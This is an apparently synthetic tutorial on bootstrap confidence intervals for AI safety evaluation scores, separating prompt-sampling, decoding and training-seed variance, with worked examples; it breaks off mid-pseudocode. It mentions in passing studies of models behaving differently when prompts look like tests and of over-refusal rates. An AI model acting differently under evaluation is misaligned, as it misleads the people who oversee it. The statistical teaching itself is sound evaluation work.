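# Separating test-set variance from training-seed variance in AI safety evaluation scores with the bootstrap

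## What an interval around a safety score can cover

Developers of large language models test a model's safety by sending it a set of prompts and counting the responses that meet some criterion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with the release of its model Claude Fable 5.1, reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% (± 0.73%) on requests that were harmful or broke the company's usage policy. This rate is the share of prompts on which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages.

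A safety score is an estimate. It would have been somewhat different with other test prompts, or if Anthropic had trained the model again with another random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. An interval around the score shows the likely size of such differences, and a common way to compute one is the bootstrap, which reuses the data already in hand. The width of the interval depends on what the evaluator imagines repeating. Estimating the variation from the choice of prompts (test-set variance) requires different data and calculations from estimating the variation from the training run (seed variance), and an interval that covers one may miss the other entirely.

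Anthropic doesn't define the ±0.73 beside its score. If 0.73 is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, the interval runs from 93.94% to 95.40%. If it is a standard error, meaning the typical size of the error in an estimate, the 95% interval is about twice as wide, from 93.2% to 96.1%. In either case, it is unclear whether the figure accounts for variation from drawing new prompts, from repeating answers to the same prompts, or both.

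Most published safety scores are refusal rates, attack success rates or benchmark averages. A refusal rate is the share of prompts or responses in which the model declines the request. Evaluators want a high rate on harmful prompts and a low rate on benign ones, where they call a refusal an over-refusal. Fable 5.1 over-refused 0.34% of benign prompts on Anthropic's consumer site. An attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour in which a judge finds that the model complied. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker extracted useful information on two queries, both dual-use, for a success rate of 1% overall and 0% on the harmful queries. A benchmark average is the mean score over a fixed collection of prompts, where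 each prompt can score a fraction of a point. If each refusal or successful attack counts as 1 and every other outcome as 0, the rates are averages too, so the same statistical methods work for all three types.

### What could have come out differently

The prompts are a small sample of possible requests. Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, and most of that gap came from requests about illegal substances. If the sample had happened to include a few more of these requests, the score would have been lower with no change in the model.

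A safety score also varies because the model's answers are partly random. A language model chooses each next piece of text from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable piece, which in practice makes the answers only approximately repeatable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that repeated samples changed the safety verdict at a mean flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. This decoding noise can shift the overall score when the test is small. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), five repetitions on 100 attack prompts gave safety rates with a standard deviation of up to 4.8 percentage points. That figure includes some randomness from the attack itself, which searches for a string of text that makes the model comply.

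Another language model usually then judges whether each response was harmful, and its verdict on the same response can vary. *HARC* (2026) treats this as the only source of variation in the scores of its unmodified models. A judge can also be consistently strict. Anthropic deliberately grades its harmful-request test conservatively, and marked down many responses that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. Rerunning the same strict judge would reproduce the same low score, so no interval built from reruns reveals the effect of the strictness.

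The seed of a training run fixes things such as the initial weights and the order of the training data, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce different models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for matched versions of the model Qwen3-8B. Across twelve stages of training, the largest gap between seeds was 8.0 percentage points for over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 2.3 points for the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests.

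Isolating the effect of the training seed takes some care because decoding noise also affects the scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for each pairing of base model and dataset, and attributes any spread at temperature 0 to the training seed. It notes that randomness in training and randomness in generation compound at temperature 0.7. *The Instability of Safety* found flips at temperature 0, so even the temperature 0 spread may include a little decoding noise.

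Finally, the training examples are also a selection. In *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) accept treating them as fixed when everyone who uses a method will train on exactly the same data. Any claim about the method's gain must then be limited to training on those particular examples.

An interval describes chance variation under one test procedure, so it doesn't cover deliberate changes to the test. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.51% (± 0.14%) for Claude Fable 5 on its consumer site. The September document lists the same model on the same site at 99.54% (± 0.07%). The score rose by 1.03 percentage points, many times either ± value, and the September caption attributes differences from earlier documents to routine evaluation updates.

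### Resampling five prompts by hand

Evaluators could measure how much a score depends on the prompts by collecting many fresh sets and scoring the model on each, but this is seldom practical. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, instead uses the existing prompts to approximate the source they came from. From a test of *n* prompts, the evaluator draws *n* at random with replacement, so some prompts may appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the score on the draw. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the recomputed scores approximates the spread that fresh sets of prompts would have produced. The method is non-parametric, meaning it does not assume that the results follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

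A model that refuses four of five harmful prompts, A, B, C and E, and complies with D has a refusal rate of 80%. Drawing five prompts with replacement might give B, D, A, A, E, which includes D once and again yields 80%. A second draw of D, C, D, B, E yields 60%, and a third of A, C, E, C, B yields 100%. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 equally likely draws, few enough to count every case, and the score depends only on how often D appears.

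| Times D appears | Refusal rate | Number of draws | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,024 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 80% | 1,280 | 41.0% |
| 2 | 60% | 640 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 40% | 160 | 5.1% |
| 4 | 20% | 20 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0% | 1 | 0.03% |

The bootstrap estimate of the standard error is the standard deviation of these scores, 17.9 percentage points. The simplest way to get a 95% interval is to sort the draws by score and cut off 2.5%, or about 78 draws, at each end. The lowest 21 draws score 0% or 20% and the next 160 score 40%, so the interval starts at 40%. It ends at 100%. With only five prompts, the interval can't be made much narrower.

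For a single rate *p* on independent prompts, the textbook formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) gives the same 17.9 points without resampling. The bootstrap is useful when no such short formula applies, for example when prompts come in related groups or when the score averages over several trained models.

The "95%" refers to the procedure that produced the interval, not to any single interval. If an evaluator repeated the whole study many times, each time redrawing everything the procedure treats as random, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the quantity being estimated. For bootstrap intervals, this percentage is only approximate, and it can be far lower with a handful of prompts.

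The example treated the prompts as random. If each verdict rests on one sampled response, the verdicts also include decoding noise, so the spread from resampling the prompts includes it too. The training seed never varied, so the interval from 40% to 100% does not measure how the score would change if the model were retrained.

### Four target quantities

Before computing anything, an evaluator has to choose what to estimate, including which prompts the estimate should cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

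A model's score on a fixed test and its expected score on new prompts from the same source can share a point estimate but need different intervals. If a model always refuses 50 prompts in a test of 100 and never refuses the other 50, its refusal rate on that test is 50% on every rerun, with no uncertainty. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √*n*, is 5 percentage points. That is far too large for the fixed test but about right for 100 new prompts from the same source. In the real data that accompany NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, this formula likewise gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

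A single average also may not show where the variation comes from. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models scored roughly 83%. In the first, on small tables of data, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but their accuracy varied a good deal from question to question. In the second, on whether arguments are logically valid, accuracy varied less between questions, but the answers to any one question were less consistent. Adding questions would help mainly with the first task, and collecting more answers per question would help mainly with the second.

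Both of NIST's measures concern models that are already trained. The other choice is whether the interval covers one trained model or the process that made it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in *The MultiBERTs* for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Many researchers had studied BERT through a single published copy. They argue that a result from that copy applies to the "artifact" and may not hold for the "procedure", meaning the architecture, training data, initialisation scheme and loss function. To study the procedure, they trained 25 copies that differ in their random initial weights and in the order of the training data. Below, a checkpoint is one trained model, and a recipe is everything that defines the training except its randomness.

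In their notation, *L*(*s*) is the expected score of the checkpoint from seed *s* over the whole population of test examples. The recipe's score, θ, is the average of *L*(*s*) over all the seeds that the training could have used. An evaluator with a finite number of checkpoints and test examples can only estimate θ, and both limits contribute to the error.

Crossing the two choices gives four targets.

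| Target quantity | What a repeat of the study would draw afresh | Resampling that fits |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint on these prompts | Responses and verdicts | Repeated responses within each prompt |
| This checkpoint on similar prompts | Prompts, responses and verdicts | Prompts (prompt bootstrap) |
| This recipe on these prompts | Training seeds, responses and verdicts | Whole checkpoints (seed bootstrap) |
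| This recipe on similar prompts | Training seeds, prompts, responses and verdicts | Checkpoints and prompts independently (two-way bootstrap) |

The first two rows are NIST's benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. *L*(*s*) belongs to the second row and θ to the fourth. Sellam and colleagues published a version of the two-way bootstrap for the fourth row, called the Multi-Bootstrap.

A release decision calls for the second row, because the company will ship one checkpoint and its users will send prompts that nobody has tested. How another training run might have turned out matters only if the company plans to retrain regularly with the same recipe. The difficulty is deciding which prompts count as "similar". Anthropic's test consists of requests chosen for being harmful, whereas OpenAI uses the distribution of conversations with an earlier model to estimate that, in ordinary use, 99.9534%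 of the outputs of GPT-5.4 Thinking will not violate its harassment policy. The two percentages describe different populations of prompts, so comparing them would reveal little about which model is safer.

Supporting a claim that a training method makes models safer requires the fourth row. Other people will run the recipe with their own seeds, so they will not see a gain that came from one lucky run. Ferrer and colleagues warn that giving both methods the same seed does not make the comparison fair, because one seed can have very different effects under different methods. They recommend several seeds for each method.

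The remaining rows have narrower uses. The first is for someone checking a published number, who needs to know whether rerunning the same test on the same model would give the same result. The third is for a fixed list of requests that every future version of a model must refuse. That list is the whole population of interest, and the open question is whether a model from the next training run will still refuse them all.

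### Two meanings of a fixed optimiser

An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. The phrase "resampling the data with the optimiser fixed" can describe two very different procedures. A prompt bootstrap resamples the test prompts without retraining the model, and measures how much an existing checkpoint's score depends on which prompts were drawn. A training-data bootstrap with a fixed seed resamples the training examples, trains a model on each resample with the same seed, and measures how much the score depends on which training examples were drawn.

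The confusion is understandable, because some uses of the bootstrap do involve retraining. The classical bootstrap recomputes an estimate on each resample, so if the estimate is a fitted model, the model has to be fitted again. *Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Systems Biology Models* (2019) describes repeating the optimisation on every resample, and the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) describe training and testing a new model in each round. Brito (2025), in *Twin-Boot*, starts two models from identical weights and trains them on separate resamples of one dataset. A safety score for a finished checkpoint, however, is an average over prompts, so recomputing it only requires averaging again.

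Neither procedure measures seed variance, because the prompt bootstrap holds the checkpoint fixed and the training-data bootstrap described here holds the seed fixed. Ferrer and colleagues advise changing the seed at each retraining. The resulting interval covers variance from seeds and training data together but doesn't show how much each contributes. To measure the effect of the seed alone, an evaluator has to repeat the training recipe several times on the same data with different seeds.

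When a paper's wording is unclear, readers can usually tell which procedure it used from the number of models trained. Resampling the test prompts ten thousand times requires one checkpoint and a few seconds of arithmetic, while resampling the training data that many times requires ten thousand training runs. Each run took Sellam and colleagues about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips for BERT, a tiny model by current standards.

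## Bootstrapping the test prompts for one trained model

An evaluator needs only the results of a completed test to estimate how one checkpoint would score on similar prompts. The calculation starts from a table with one row per prompt. Each row holds the verdict on the model's answer, such as 1 for a harmful compliance and 0 for anything else, or the average verdict if the model answered the prompt several times.

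```
for each prompt i from 1 to n:
    row[i] = average verdict over the responses to prompt i
score = average of all n rows

repeat 10,000 times:
    draw n row numbers from 1 to n, with replacement
    save the average of the drawn rows

standard error = standard deviation of the saved averages
95% interval   = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the saved averages
```

The loop draws whole rows, so all the responses to a prompt enter or leave a resample together.

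A row can hold something other than an average. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for how models misuse stored memories about a user, takes three responses to each safety prompt and counts the prompt as failed if any of them is bad. GPT-5.2 used memories from an irrelevant part of the user's life on 4.0% of prompts, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 1.5% to 7.0%. This rule changes what is being estimated. A model that fails on 5% of its responses to every prompt would fail on about 14% of prompts under it.

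### A worked example with 400 prompts

Suppose a model answers 400 independent harmful prompts once each and complies harmfully with 80, so its harmful compliance rate is 20%. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2.0 percentage points, and the bootstrap gives the same figure apart from a little simulation error. The 95% interval runs from about 16% to 24%.

The evaluator might hope to narrow this by collecting five responses per prompt. How much that helps depends on where the variation comes from. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits it into two parts:

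total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Each prompt has a long-run rate, the share of responses that would be harmful compliances if the model answered that prompt indefinitely. Data variance is the variance of these rates across prompts. Prediction variance is the decoding noise, measured as the variance of repeated answers around each prompt's rate, averaged across prompts. With one response per prompt, the bootstrap interval reflects both variances.

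In the example, the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose 0.12 of it lies between prompts and 0.04 within them. Averaging *K* responses per prompt divides only the within-prompt part by *K*, so the standard error is √((0.12 + 0.04/*K*)/400). Five responses per prompt reduce the standard error from 2.0 to 1.79 points, and more responses cannot reduce it below 1.73.

An evaluator who resampled the 2,000 individual responses, as if each had come from a separate prompt, would get a very different answer.

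| Responses per prompt | Standard error, resampling prompts | Standard error, resampling responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 points | 2.00 points |
| 2 | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.76 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 0.20 |

With five responses per prompt, resampling prompts gives an interval from 16.5% to 23.5%, and resampling responses gives one from 18.2% to 21.8%. The second interval is too narrow for new prompts, because most of the extra responses only repeat what the first response to the same prompt showed, and they add no information about prompts outside the test. Miller (2024) makes the same objection in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* to computing one standard error over all the pooled answers, since several answers to one question are not independent draws. The standard error of 0.89 points from resampling responses would have been correct if each of the 2,000 queries had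 used a different prompt.

If each prompt has *m* responses and two responses to the same prompt have correlation ρ, the true variance of the score is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times the pooled figure. This factor is called the design effect. Here *m* is 5 and ρ is 0.12/0.16 = 0.75, so the design effect is 4. The correct interval is therefore twice as wide as the pooled one, and the 2,000 responses carry as much information as 500 independent ones.

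Errors of this size occur in published work. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 responses to 350 prompts to audit Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.171, partly because the responses came from eight model variants under three sets of instructions. But with about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was still 5.15, so intervals that treated the responses as independent were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), the 500 simulated survey respondents shared between 56 and 120 distinct prompts, and resampling the prompts instead of the respondents made the median interval 2.27 times wider.

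### Measuring the decoding noise

The evaluator needs at least two responses per prompt to estimate the split between 0.12 and 0.04. The prediction variance is the sample variance of each prompt's verdicts (dividing by *K* − 1), averaged over prompts. The data variance is the variance of the row averages minus the prediction variance divided by *K*. In the example, five responses per prompt would give row averages with a variance of 0.128, and subtracting 0.04/5 recovers 0.12.

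The subtraction matters most when the data variance is small. Wang tested the estimates on pairs of models answering MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five responses per problem. Without the subtraction, the estimated data variance was typically off by 70%, even when Wang enlarged the sample to 2,000 problems, because the bias comes from having few responses per problem and adding problems doesn't remove it.

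Many papers instead run the whole test a few times and report the standard deviation of the overall scores. This captures decoding noise, though inefficiently, and ignores the choice of prompts. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions answered five times, the variance estimate from the five overall scores was about 500 times more variable than the estimate from the question-level results. The question-level method assumes that decoding randomness is independent across questions. Wang notes that this assumption fails for training seeds, since retraining can change many answers together.

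*The Instability of Safety* has the most detailed measurements for refusals. It tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five decoding seeds at each of four temperatures. A decoding seed fixes the random choices made while generating text and does not affect training. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

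Across all 20 responses, the label changed at least once on 18.4% of requests for the steadiest model, Gemma 3 12B, and on 27.7% for the least steady, Qwen3 8B. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed among the five responses at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
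| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Some of these flips come from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 had 81 requests with mixed labels, and on nine of them its five responses were identical, so the judge had labelled the same text differently. Other flips depend on the three-way labelling. Over all temperatures and models, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped, but this fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and 11.4% when it counted as refusal. Instability also varied by topic. In an exploratory analysis, a request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. This applied to 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

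A flip rate counts a prompt that splits four to one the same as a prompt that splits three to two, so it is not a variance. With yes-or-no verdicts and five responses per prompt, a prediction variance of 0.04 corresponds to mixed verdicts on between 13% and 20% of prompts. The three-way labels in the table overstate the share of prompts with mixed yes-or-no verdicts, so 0.04 is probably high for models like these, even at temperature 1. The choice of prompts will therefore often matter more than the decoding for a single model's refusal rate.

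Lowering the temperature is a poor way to shrink the interval. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly if that chance was above one half and always incorrectly otherwise. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance, which extra responses can't reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, with about the same total. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself, so the test should use the temperature at which people will use the model.

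### Related prompts and fixed categories

The calculation so far assumes that the prompts are independent, but safety prompts often aren't. A test author may write one jailbreak template and insert 20 different requests, or paraphrase one request ten times. Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that prompts from the same template or paraphrase family give correlated results, so counting prompts overstates the evidence.

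Miller applied the standard remedy from the social sciences, clustered standard errors, to language model evaluation. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.10 on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, and 1.88 on MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in several languages. A safety test with translations of every prompt has the same structure as MGSM.

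The bootstrap accounts for related prompts by drawing whole clusters. The evaluator gives every prompt a family label, then draws families with replacement, counting a family twice if it is drawn twice. Each drawn family keeps all its prompts and responses, and the total score is divided by the number of prompts drawn. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a Python library function that does this from a table of results per prompt. *Beyond Detection* (2026) used the method to test models meant to protect people from AI-generated scams. Its scenarios came in 20 families of matched variants, and each of 10,000 resamples drew 20 families with all their variants.

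If the 400 prompts in the worked example came from 40 templates with ten prompts each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error would rise from 2.0 to 3.8 points, and the interval would run from about 12% to 28%. The size of the correction varies widely across real benchmarks. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, got intervals 11% to 27% wider by resampling groups of related comparisons. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, about 45 questions came from each underlying rule, and their results had a correlation near 0.9. Accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

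The cluster bootstrap becomes unreliable when there are few clusters, however many responses each one holds. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items with 84 responses each to test whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Harmful compliance was so rare that the statistical model could not be fitted on 26 of 1,000 resamples, and the study used a formula for that result instead. A variant called the hierarchical bootstrap draws clusters and then draws again within each one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested it in simulations of texts grouped by author. Its intervals were more accurate than those of the plain cluster bootstrap when each author had a moderate number of texts, but too wide when each had only a few.

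If the test author fixed the number of prompts in each category in advance, the evaluator should resample within each category, because a repeat of the study would keep the same mix. For example, if the 400 prompts were designed to include 200 about drugs and 200 about fraud, every resample should draw 200 from each. If the model complied with 70 of the drug prompts and 10 of the fraud prompts, this stratified bootstrap gives a standard error of 1.85 points instead of 2.0, since the gap between categories no longer adds to the variation. Stratifying can be combined with clustering. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), a survey study, resampled people within five experimental groups and kept each person's answers together.

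Whether a category is a stratum or a cluster depends on the claim. A developer who reports performance on 16 named policy areas can treat the areas as fixed strata. Someone who wants to generalise to kinds of harm that the test left out has to treat them as a small sample of clusters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, as sampled clusters. After the correction for clustering, the test's 12,032 questions were too few to separate some models with adjacent ranks.

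### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose a second model complies harmfully with 60 of the same 400 prompts, a rate of 15%, which is 5 points below the first model's. Suppose also that 50 prompts drew a harmful response from both models, 30 from only the first, and 10 from only the second. A paired bootstrap takes the difference between the two models' results on each prompt and resamples those differences. The 5-point difference then has a standard error of 1.6 points and a 95% interval from 1.9 to 8.1. If the evaluator instead treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error is 2.7 points and the interval runs from about −0.3 to 10.3, which includes zero.

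Pairing works because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and subtraction removes the shared difficulty:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

An evaluator testing several models can use the same bootstrap draws of prompts for all of them, as *Beyond Detection* did. An overlap between two models' separate intervals doesn't show that the models are equally safe. The evaluator also shouldn't widen the paired interval for the difference between two models with a design effect for repeated prompts. *Who Gets Named* (2026), in which four models answered the same 120 prompts, points out that this correction would go in the wrong direction for comparisons between models.

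Pairing also changes which kind of noise is larger. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that paired prediction noise usually exceeds paired data noise, at least at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from decoding.

This is compatible with the worked example, in which prompts account for three quarters of one model's variance. Suppose two models each have a data variance of 0.12 and a prediction variance of 0.04, and their long-run rates on the prompts have a correlation of 0.8. The data variance of the difference between their scores is 2 × 0.12 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.048. The two models decode independently, so their prediction variances add up to 0.08. Using five responses per prompt instead of one reduces the standard error of the difference by 29%, from 1.79 to 1.26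 points, compared with 11% for one model's score. Repeated responses therefore improve the precision of comparisons more than that of single scores.

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers. We don't know whether the same pattern holds for refusals, and the answer may depend on how many borderline requests a test contains.

### Choosing between the bootstrap and a formula

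Miller points out that for an average over many independent prompts, the standard deviation of the prompt scores divided by √*n* gives the same standard error as the bootstrap, so resampling is unnecessary. Formulas also exist for clustered and paired scores. For paired comparisons, Wang shows that the bootstrap, the variance formula and the sign test, which uses only the prompts where the models differ, give essentially the same answer. The bootstrap is therefore most useful for more complicated scores, such as a ranking fitted to pairwise comparisons, and for sampling schemes that combine several features.

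The standard error formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) is correct only when every row is 0 or 1. The worked example has five responses per prompt, so it has rows such as 0.2 and 0.8, and the formula would give 2.0 points instead of 1.79. Miller found the same mistake in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, where the formula was applied to fractional scores.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval is an alternative to the percentile interval in the pseudocode. It moves the percentile interval's two cut-off points based on the share of resampled scores that fall below the observed score and on how lopsided the data are. The software estimates the lopsidedness by recomputing the score with each row left out in turn.

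Anglin compared several interval methods in simulations with 10 to 250 observations and true rates from 50% to 95%. The plain percentile interval and the textbook interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, were the least accurate and sometimes contained the true rate far less than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, a formula that pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%, did better. For an observed rate of 88% on 30 cases, the textbook interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval from 71.9% to 95.5%.

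With 80 compliances on 400 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 16.4% to 24.2% and the textbook interval from 16.1% to 23.9%, so the choice hardly matters. Wilson is a sensible default for a single rate with one response per prompt, and BCa is an option for averaged rows or other scores that Wilson doesn't cover. Neither form of the bootstrap can produce a useful interval when every row is the same, as when a test finds no failures, because every resample then has the same score.

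### What retraining would change

The rows include any random errors the judge made, but not the effect of choosing a different judge or rewording its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in one safety benchmark's average score to the choice of judge.

The interval also leaves out variation between training runs. More prompts and responses give a more precise estimate of this checkpoint's rate, but a retrained model's rate could still lie well outside the interval.

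*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports both bootstrap intervals and repeated training runs for one recipe. The study edited Qwen3-14B to suppress its refusals, then trained the edited model further on human preferences. It ran this last stage five times, changing only the random state, and the five resulting models refused 13%, 14%, 15%, 15% and 16% of harmful prompts. The study's bootstrap intervals for refusal rates resample 100 prompts, which gives an interval of about 8% to 22% for a model that refuses 15% of them. All five rates fall inside that interval, but it is computed from one model's responses, so it would have been just as wide if the other four runs had produced models that refused 5% or 40%.

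## Splitting the spread between prompts and training seeds

To separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the training seed, an evaluator tests several checkpoints, trained with the same recipe but different seeds, on the same prompts. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The verdicts form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each checkpoint.

### Four sources of variance

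Every verdict in the table is the sum of five parts:

verdict = mean + seed effect + prompt effect + interaction + decoding noise

The mean is the recipe's average rate over all training seeds and all similar prompts, which Sellam and colleagues call θ. The seed effect is how far one checkpoint's average rate over all similar prompts is above or below that mean. The prompt effect is how far one prompt's average rate over all training seeds is above or below it. A checkpoint's long-run rate on a particular prompt usually differs from the sum of the mean and these two effects, and the difference is the prompt-by-seed interaction. Decoding noise is the difference between a single verdict and the long-run rate.

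The last four parts each have mean zero and their own variance. Suppose each of *S* checkpoints gives *K* responses to each of *N* prompts.

| Variance | Source | Separate draws in the table |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Seed effect | *S* |
| *B* | Prompt effect | *N* |
| *C* | Interaction | *S* × *N* |
| *E* | Decoding noise | *S* × *N* × *K* |

Averaging independent draws divides their variance by the number of draws. The four parts are uncorrelated with one another, so the variance of the average over the whole table is a simple sum:

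Var(average) = *A*/*S* + *B*/*N* + *C*/(*SN*) + *E*/(*SNK*)

Adding prompts shrinks every term except *A*/*S*, and adding checkpoints shrinks every term except *B*/*N*. Adding responses shrinks only the last term. The formula requires seeds and prompts to be drawn independently, but it does not require normal distributions. It also allows retraining to shift different prompts by different amounts, because *C* includes the variation left over after the seed and prompt effects.

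The same structure occurs in any table with one set of things as rows and another as columns. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) gives the corresponding formula for film ratings, with customers and films in place of checkpoints and prompts, and allows for customers who rated only some of the films. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) extends it to three or more sets.

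### What each bootstrap counts

A prompt bootstrap on this table resamples rows, after averaging each row over the *S* checkpoints. Every row contains the same checkpoints, so the average seed effect is identical in all of them and adds nothing to the spread. The rows differ in their prompt effects, in their averages of *S* interactions, and in their averages of *SK* decoding errors. The bootstrap therefore estimates

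prompt bootstrap variance = (*B* + *C*/*S* + *E*/(*SK*)) / *N*

A seed bootstrap resamples columns, after averaging each column over the *N* prompts. The prompt effects now cancel, which leaves

seed bootstrap variance = (*A* + *C*/*N* + *E*/(*NK*)) / *S*

Each result is correct for its own target quantity, but neither isolates a single component. Adding the two counts the interaction and the decoding noise twice. If *A* and *B* were both zero, the sum would be double the true variance, and the interval would be 41% too wide.

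The seed bootstrap also underestimates variance, which matters when there are few checkpoints. Resampling *S* checkpoints gives, on average, (*S* − 1)/*S* of the variance in the formula, so with five checkpoints the evaluator should multiply the bootstrap variance by 5/4. The same correction for 400 prompts is 400/399, which makes no practical difference.

### Five checkpoints and 400 prompts

Suppose each of five checkpoints answers the 400 harmful prompts from the earlier example once, and their average harmful compliance rate is again 20%. Let *A* = 0.0009, *B* = 0.09, *C* = 0.03 and *E* = 0.0391. This value of *A* means the checkpoints' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The data variance of 0.12 in the earlier example was *B* + *C*, because with only one checkpoint we cannot tell which differences between prompts would survive retraining.

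The table gives the contributions to the variance of the average, in squared percentage points.

| Source | Correct total | Prompt bootstrap | Seed bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed effect | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Prompt effect | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Decoding noise | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 4.40 | 2.60 | 2.15 |
| Standard error | 2.10 points | 1.61 points | 1.46 points |

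Adding the two bootstrap variances gives a standard error of 2.18 points, so double counting has little effect here, but leaving out a source of variance has a larger one. If the errors are roughly normal, a 95% interval from the prompt bootstrap alone would contain the recipe's rate about 87% of the time, and one from the seed bootstrap alone about 83%.

Resampling all 2,000 verdicts as if they were independent would repeat the earlier mistake and again give a standard error of only 0.89 points. Each verdict shares its checkpoint with 399 others and its prompt with four others, so this understates the seed term by a factor of about 400 and the prompt term by a factor of about 5. The factors can be much larger. Owen found that treating 100 million Netflix ratings as independent understated the films' contribution by a factor of about 56,200.

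The seed effect is easy to overlook because it makes up only 0.6% of the variance of a single verdict, but it makes up 41% of the variance of the average. Its share is larger in the average because the table contains 400 draws of the prompt effect to average over and only five of the seed effect.

With a single checkpoint, the imbalance is worse. The prompt bootstrap gives a standard error of 1.99 points, which is correct for that checkpoint. But as an estimate of the recipe's rate, the checkpoint's score has a standard error of √(0.0009 + 0.1591/400), or 3.60 points. The 95% interval from the prompt bootstrap therefore contains the recipe's true rate only about 72% of the time. Using 4,000 prompts would reduce that coverage to about 31%, because the interval would narrow while the seed variance stayed the same.

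### Recovering the components

The evaluator can separate the components by subtraction, using analysis of variance. This requires each checkpoint's average over all prompts, each prompt's average over all checkpoints, and each cell's average over its *K* verdicts.

```
mean      = average of the whole table
V_seed    = sum over s of (checkpoint[s] - mean)^2 / (S - 1)
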